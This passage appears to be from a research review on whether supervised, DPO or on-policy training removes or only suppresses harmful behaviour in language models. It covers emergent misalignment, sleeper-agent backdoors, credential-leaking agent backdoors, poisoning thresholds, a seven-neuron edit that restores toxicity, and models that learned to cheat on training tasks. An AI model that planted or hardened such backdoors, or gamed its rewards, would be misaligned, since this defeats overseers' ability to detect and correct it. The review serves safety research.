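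$Z$ is the probability of a correct response, and the first term compares the two models' probabilities of answering correctly. The signs $+$ and $-$ mark the distributions over correct and incorrect responses. An ordinary penalty therefore preserves both the total probability of wrong answers and their relative probabilities. The proposed alternative keeps only the middle term, so it doesn't penalize the model for moving away from wrong answers.

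The same formula applies if "incorrect" means harmful, although a forward KL penalty has little effect on very rare responses. On-policy training usually preserved old skills without any KL penalty, so the penalty can't be the main reason for retention.

A larger change to the model also doesn't make it safer. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 86% and 60% of harmful requests after supervised training on 100 harmless examples. Adding a fixed prefix, with no further training, cut these rates to 35% and 2%. The supervised training had made the refusals harder to elicit but had not erased them, and it might hide a harmful behaviour in the same way.

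Supervised training on unrelated data can also partly undo a harmful change. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models whose refusals had been weakened by an edit to their weights. One pass over 243,000 ordinary instruction examples restored part of the refusal behaviour in every model. The models' ability to help with cyberattacks fell in half of them and rose in the other half. The study had no on-policy run for comparison, so it can't show whether supervised or on-policy training would have restored more of the refusal behaviour.

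In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made the models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After further supervised training on up to 10,000 ordinary chat examples, the models could appear safe on standard questions but still gave harmful answers when a prompt contained code-related cues. So supervised training can also preserve harmful behaviour on prompts unlike its training examples.

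Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar effect. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 22.3% of questions and GPT-4.1 gave them to 31.2% when told to format their answers as Python strings. Without that instruction, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1's below 2.1%, even with 90% insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on bad behaviour together with a prompt that presented it as acceptable. When the training responses came from the model itself, hidden misalignment was usually lower but didn't disappear. These experiments are about how models acquire harmful behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about removing it.

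The missing experiment would repair one copy of a harmful model with supervised training and another with on-policy training, then test both on prompts unlike those used for the repair. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared six ways to misalign and realign four models, but did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes robust recovery from this kind of broad misalignment as largely unexplored.

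A related result suggests that on-policy repair could be difficult. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used GRPO in an environment where models could learn to exploit users harmfully. Two base models without safety training learned to do so, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. The paper attributes this to safety-trained models rarely producing harmful responses for the reward to reinforce. By the same reasoning, a model that had become harmful on certain prompts would rarely produce good responses to them for the reward to reinforce.

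## Planted and latent harmful behaviours after safety training

Some harmful behaviours are common, but only on very rare prompts. A model that writes dangerous code whenever, and only when, a certain phrase appears will pass any test that lacks the phrase. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor if someone planted it. Backdoors are useful for experiments because their trigger and starting rate are known, so researchers can measure how much of the behaviour each kind of training removes.

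### Training without the trigger

If no training prompt contains the trigger, neither offline nor on-policy training meets the harmful response, and any change in it is a side effect of training on other prompts. The KL penalty doesn't apply to the missing prompts either. Write $x^*$ for a triggered prompt and $y^*$ for the harmful response to it. A small update of size $\eta$ in direction $u$ then changes the log-probability of that response by roughly

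$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x^*) \approx \eta \, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x^*), \; u \big\rangle$$

If the model stored separate parameters for every prompt, the inner product would be zero and the backdoor would keep its original rate under any method. Real networks share parameters between prompts, so the inner product can have either sign. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar first-order argument to study how harmless training weakens a backdoor.

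If one query in a million contains the trigger, a training set of 100,000 ordinary prompts has about a 10% chance of including it at least once. If developers find the trigger and add it to the prompts, the model will produce the harmful response immediately during on-policy training, but it may not produce a good response to reinforce. Supervised training on a good answer from another source avoids this problem. When a behaviour is rare because its trigger is rare, the choice of prompts therefore matters more than the choice between offline and on-policy training.

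Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that tampering with 0.5% of the preference data could plant a harmful behaviour through DPO, while PPO-based methods needed at least 4%. Their experiments concern planting backdoors, but if DPO can teach a triggered behaviour with so few pairs, it could presumably also remove one with few pairs, provided developers knew the trigger.

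### *Sleeper Agents* and attempts to repeat it

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known test of safety training on planted behaviour. It planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models. One made the model repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a tag, and another made it write insecure code when the prompt contained a particular cue. The study then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and penalises it.

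Dubiński and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the triggered behaviour could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could hide the behaviour by teaching models to recognise the real trigger more accurately. The models then stopped showing the behaviour on the prompts that testers had found, but still showed it when the trigger was present.

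The reinforcement learning runs used PPO with rewards from a preference model. According to Zhan and colleagues, the code backdoor stayed active, and in one configuration the model inserted slightly more security holes after training than before. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

Attempts to repeat the experiment with Llama models have given mixed results. All the models initially showed the planted behaviour every time the trigger appeared. Supervised safety training mostly removed it from one 70-billion-parameter model but failed on two others. These differed from the first in the optimiser used to plant the behaviour, or in whether the planting used answers written with reasoning that was then removed. The most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, contrary to the original finding that backdoors persist more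 in larger models. In some runs the behaviour disappeared and then came back as the same training continued.

Training these models to talk like a pirate worked better on most of them. It stopped the planted behaviour in those models, probably because the new style spread to triggered prompts as well. The behaviour returned when further training restored normal speech. A test between those two stages would not have detected it.

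### Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models that work as software agents. A trigger in a file or task description led the agent to leak private credentials. They measured the backdoor after each of two training stages. The first was 3,000 updates of supervised training on successful, harmless work, and the second was 150 steps of GRPO, which rewarded the agent for fixing software problems. Neither stage was specifically safety training, and neither used the trigger.

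| Model | After planting | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The figures are the share of 100 triggered test cases in which the agent issued the harmful command. The agent never issued it in the 100 matching cases without the trigger. Offline supervised training removed most of the planted behaviour, and on-policy training left the rest unchanged. This is the opposite of what was suspected about offline training, but it fits the finding that supervised training on another model's answers disrupts old behaviour more than reinforcement learning does.

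The contrast is less decisive for two reasons. Reinforcement learning always came second, so it acted only on behaviours that had already survived one round of training. It also changed the agents' performance on the tasks it rewarded very little, which makes it a weak test of how such training might affect other behaviour. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, the 7-billion-parameter agent went from 20 solved to 27, the smallest agent stayed at 20, and the largest fell from 16 to 14.

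When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the interaction, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could easily be chance with 100 test cases. Zhan and colleagues don't settle what causes such increases, but they point to a similar result in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), where GRPO made agents better at their tasks and left a planted behaviour essentially unchanged.

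The rates also depend on how the behaviour was planted. Zhan and colleagues showed that they can be much higher when a supplier prepares the model to withstand later training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 74% of attacks succeeded after supervised training and 76% after reinforcement learning.

### Backdoors that preference training did remove

Other planted behaviours are quite easy to suppress. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made Llama and Qwen models comply with harmful requests when a short phrase was present. Clean preference training on a harmlessness dataset, with either DPO or PPO, then brought the rate of triggered compliance close to zero at every model size they tried.

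The result shows that training on a fixed dataset was enough to suppress a triggered behaviour, even though the trigger was absent from the dataset. The harmlessness data presumably contained many requests like the test questions, so learning to refuse them carried over to the same requests with the trigger phrase added. The result doesn't show whether PPO or DPO is better, because the models started with different backdoors. Those later trained with PPO had learned from about 90 harmful examples, and those later trained with DPO from about 22.

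Supervised training had a similar effect in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Simulated safety data nearly eliminated a planted behaviour in Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 100 good examples sharply reduced but did not eliminate a backdoor learned from 90 or 180 examples.

Some planted behaviours may be harder to remove than others because safety data rarely cover them. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted four kinds of unwanted behaviour, three of them tied to a trigger, in 0.1% of the pretraining text. After supervised training and DPO, the model still leaked the contents of its prompt, expressed manipulated beliefs and produced useless text instead of answering. Only the planted compliance with harmful requests did not survive. Safety data contain many examples of refusing harmful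 requests, and probably very few that bear on the other three behaviours.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivated their backdoor without eliminating it. They base this on runs that also used tampered preference data. Under PPO, planting the backdoor or tampering with the preference data had little lasting effect alone, but doing both produced the harmful behaviour. This evidence is indirect because the tampered preference training replaced the clean training in those runs, so the backdoor never went through the training said to have deactivated it.

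### What DPO left inside GPT-2

Researchers can also look for a suppressed behaviour inside the network. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) does this for toxic language in GPT-2 medium, which the model had picked up from ordinary web text without anyone planting it.

Their analysis concerns the feed-forward part of each layer, which adds a sum of fixed vectors to the model's running representation $h$ of the text:

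$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i \, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma\big( k_i \cdot h \big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function, not the logistic function of the preference model. Each term is one neuron. The key $k_i$ determines which representations activate the neuron, and the value vector $v_i$ makes certain words more likely when the neuron is active. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the representation that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, then searched for value vectors pointing the same way. Many of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities. On prompts chosen because they provoke extreme language, subtracting one of them from the final layer's representation lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

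They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, with little loss of general language quality. Yet the weights had barely changed. Every group of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic value vectors were essentially intact. DPO had made many tiny adjustments in earlier layers, which together shifted $h$ away from the regions that activate the toxic neurons.

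A small edit to seven of the model's roughly 98,000 feed-forward neurons, without further training, reversed the improvement. The score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the quality of the text didn't suffer. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic language without removing it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that DPO changes the weights very little, but dispute how those changes reduce toxicity. They repeated the training on four models and then copied only the toxic neurons' new activation levels into each original model. If DPO worked mainly by lowering those neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

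| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | After copying the 256 most toxic neurons | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The GPT-2 scores differ from Lee and colleagues' because the two papers used different toxicity classifiers. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the neurons. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved the representation away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net improvement.

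Given this correction, the seven-neuron edit doesn't show that DPO worked by quieting those neurons, because turning up a few toxic neurons can make a model toxic even if DPO's effect came mostly from elsewhere. The edit does show that the neurons could still make the model toxic after training. Deleting them probably wouldn't make DPO's improvement permanent in the larger models, where toxicity seems to be spread much more widely.

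Neither paper compared DPO with on-policy training. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL term kept the changes small and evenly spread, and PPO's usual objective contains a similar term. This gives some reason to expect that PPO would leave the same components in place, but confirming it would require an experiment.

### Suppressing a behaviour and removing it

Training suppresses a behaviour if it makes the model unlikely to show that behaviour on the prompts it normally receives. To remove the behaviour, training must also eliminate the model's capacity for it. One way to test for removal is to compare the effort needed to restore the behaviour with the effort needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it. If restoring it takes much less effort, the first model has kept some capacity for the behaviour.

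By this standard, DPO suppressed toxicity in GPT-2, and pirate training suppressed the planted behaviour in the Llama models. The results for clean DPO and PPO on planted compliance are ambiguous, because a triggered rate near zero could mean the behaviour was either suppressed or removed. A model's ability to write a harmful answer may not change at all as its chance of giving that answer falls from one in a thousand to one in a million.

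A suppressed behaviour may cause almost no harm if a company keeps the weights private and users send only ordinary prompts. The distinction between suppressing a behaviour and removing it matters more when others can edit or retrain the model, or when users can search for prompts that restore the behaviour. The theory about forward and reverse KL concerns output probabilities, so even if it correctly predicts that on-policy training makes a harmful behaviour rarer, the model might still be able to produce it.

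### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

One objection to the backdoor experiments is that a natural fault would probably be less persistent than a planted one. The experimenters trained their models on many examples of one behaviour with one clear cue, sometimes until the behaviour appeared every time. They also damaged some of the models. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the 30-billion-parameter agent solved 33.7% of benchmark tasks before the backdoor was planted and 6.7% afterwards. A backdoor's survival in such a damaged model is poor evidence about whether an undamaged model would keep a behaviour it learned by accident.

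*Three types of model organism*, a post about models that researchers build to exhibit a particular fault, accepts part of this objection. It classes sleeper agents as worst cases, meant to make the problem as hard as possible for a safety technique. A failure on a worst case shows that a technique isn't reliable in general, but not how often it would fail in practice. Many planted behaviours have also turned out to be fragile.

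Better evidence comes from behaviours that nobody designed to persist, such as GPT-2's toxicity. Dubiński and colleagues give another example, in which the trigger arose by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions about money or boredom. When the same questions mentioned the sea or fishing, it gave harmful answers unrelated to cooking up to 8.7% of the time.

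In the insecure-code experiments, harmful behaviour survived supervised repair but was rare, even with the right cue. After supervised training on 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 0.41% of questions that came with a code-related cue, or about ten out of 2,400. Models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code did so 25% of the time with the same cue.

The closest on-policy counterpart is a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues discuss. Its models had learned to cheat on their training tasks, which led to wider misbehaviour that nobody had trained directly. On-policy reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, a situation the training prompts didn't cover. The two studies used different models,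 behaviours and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.
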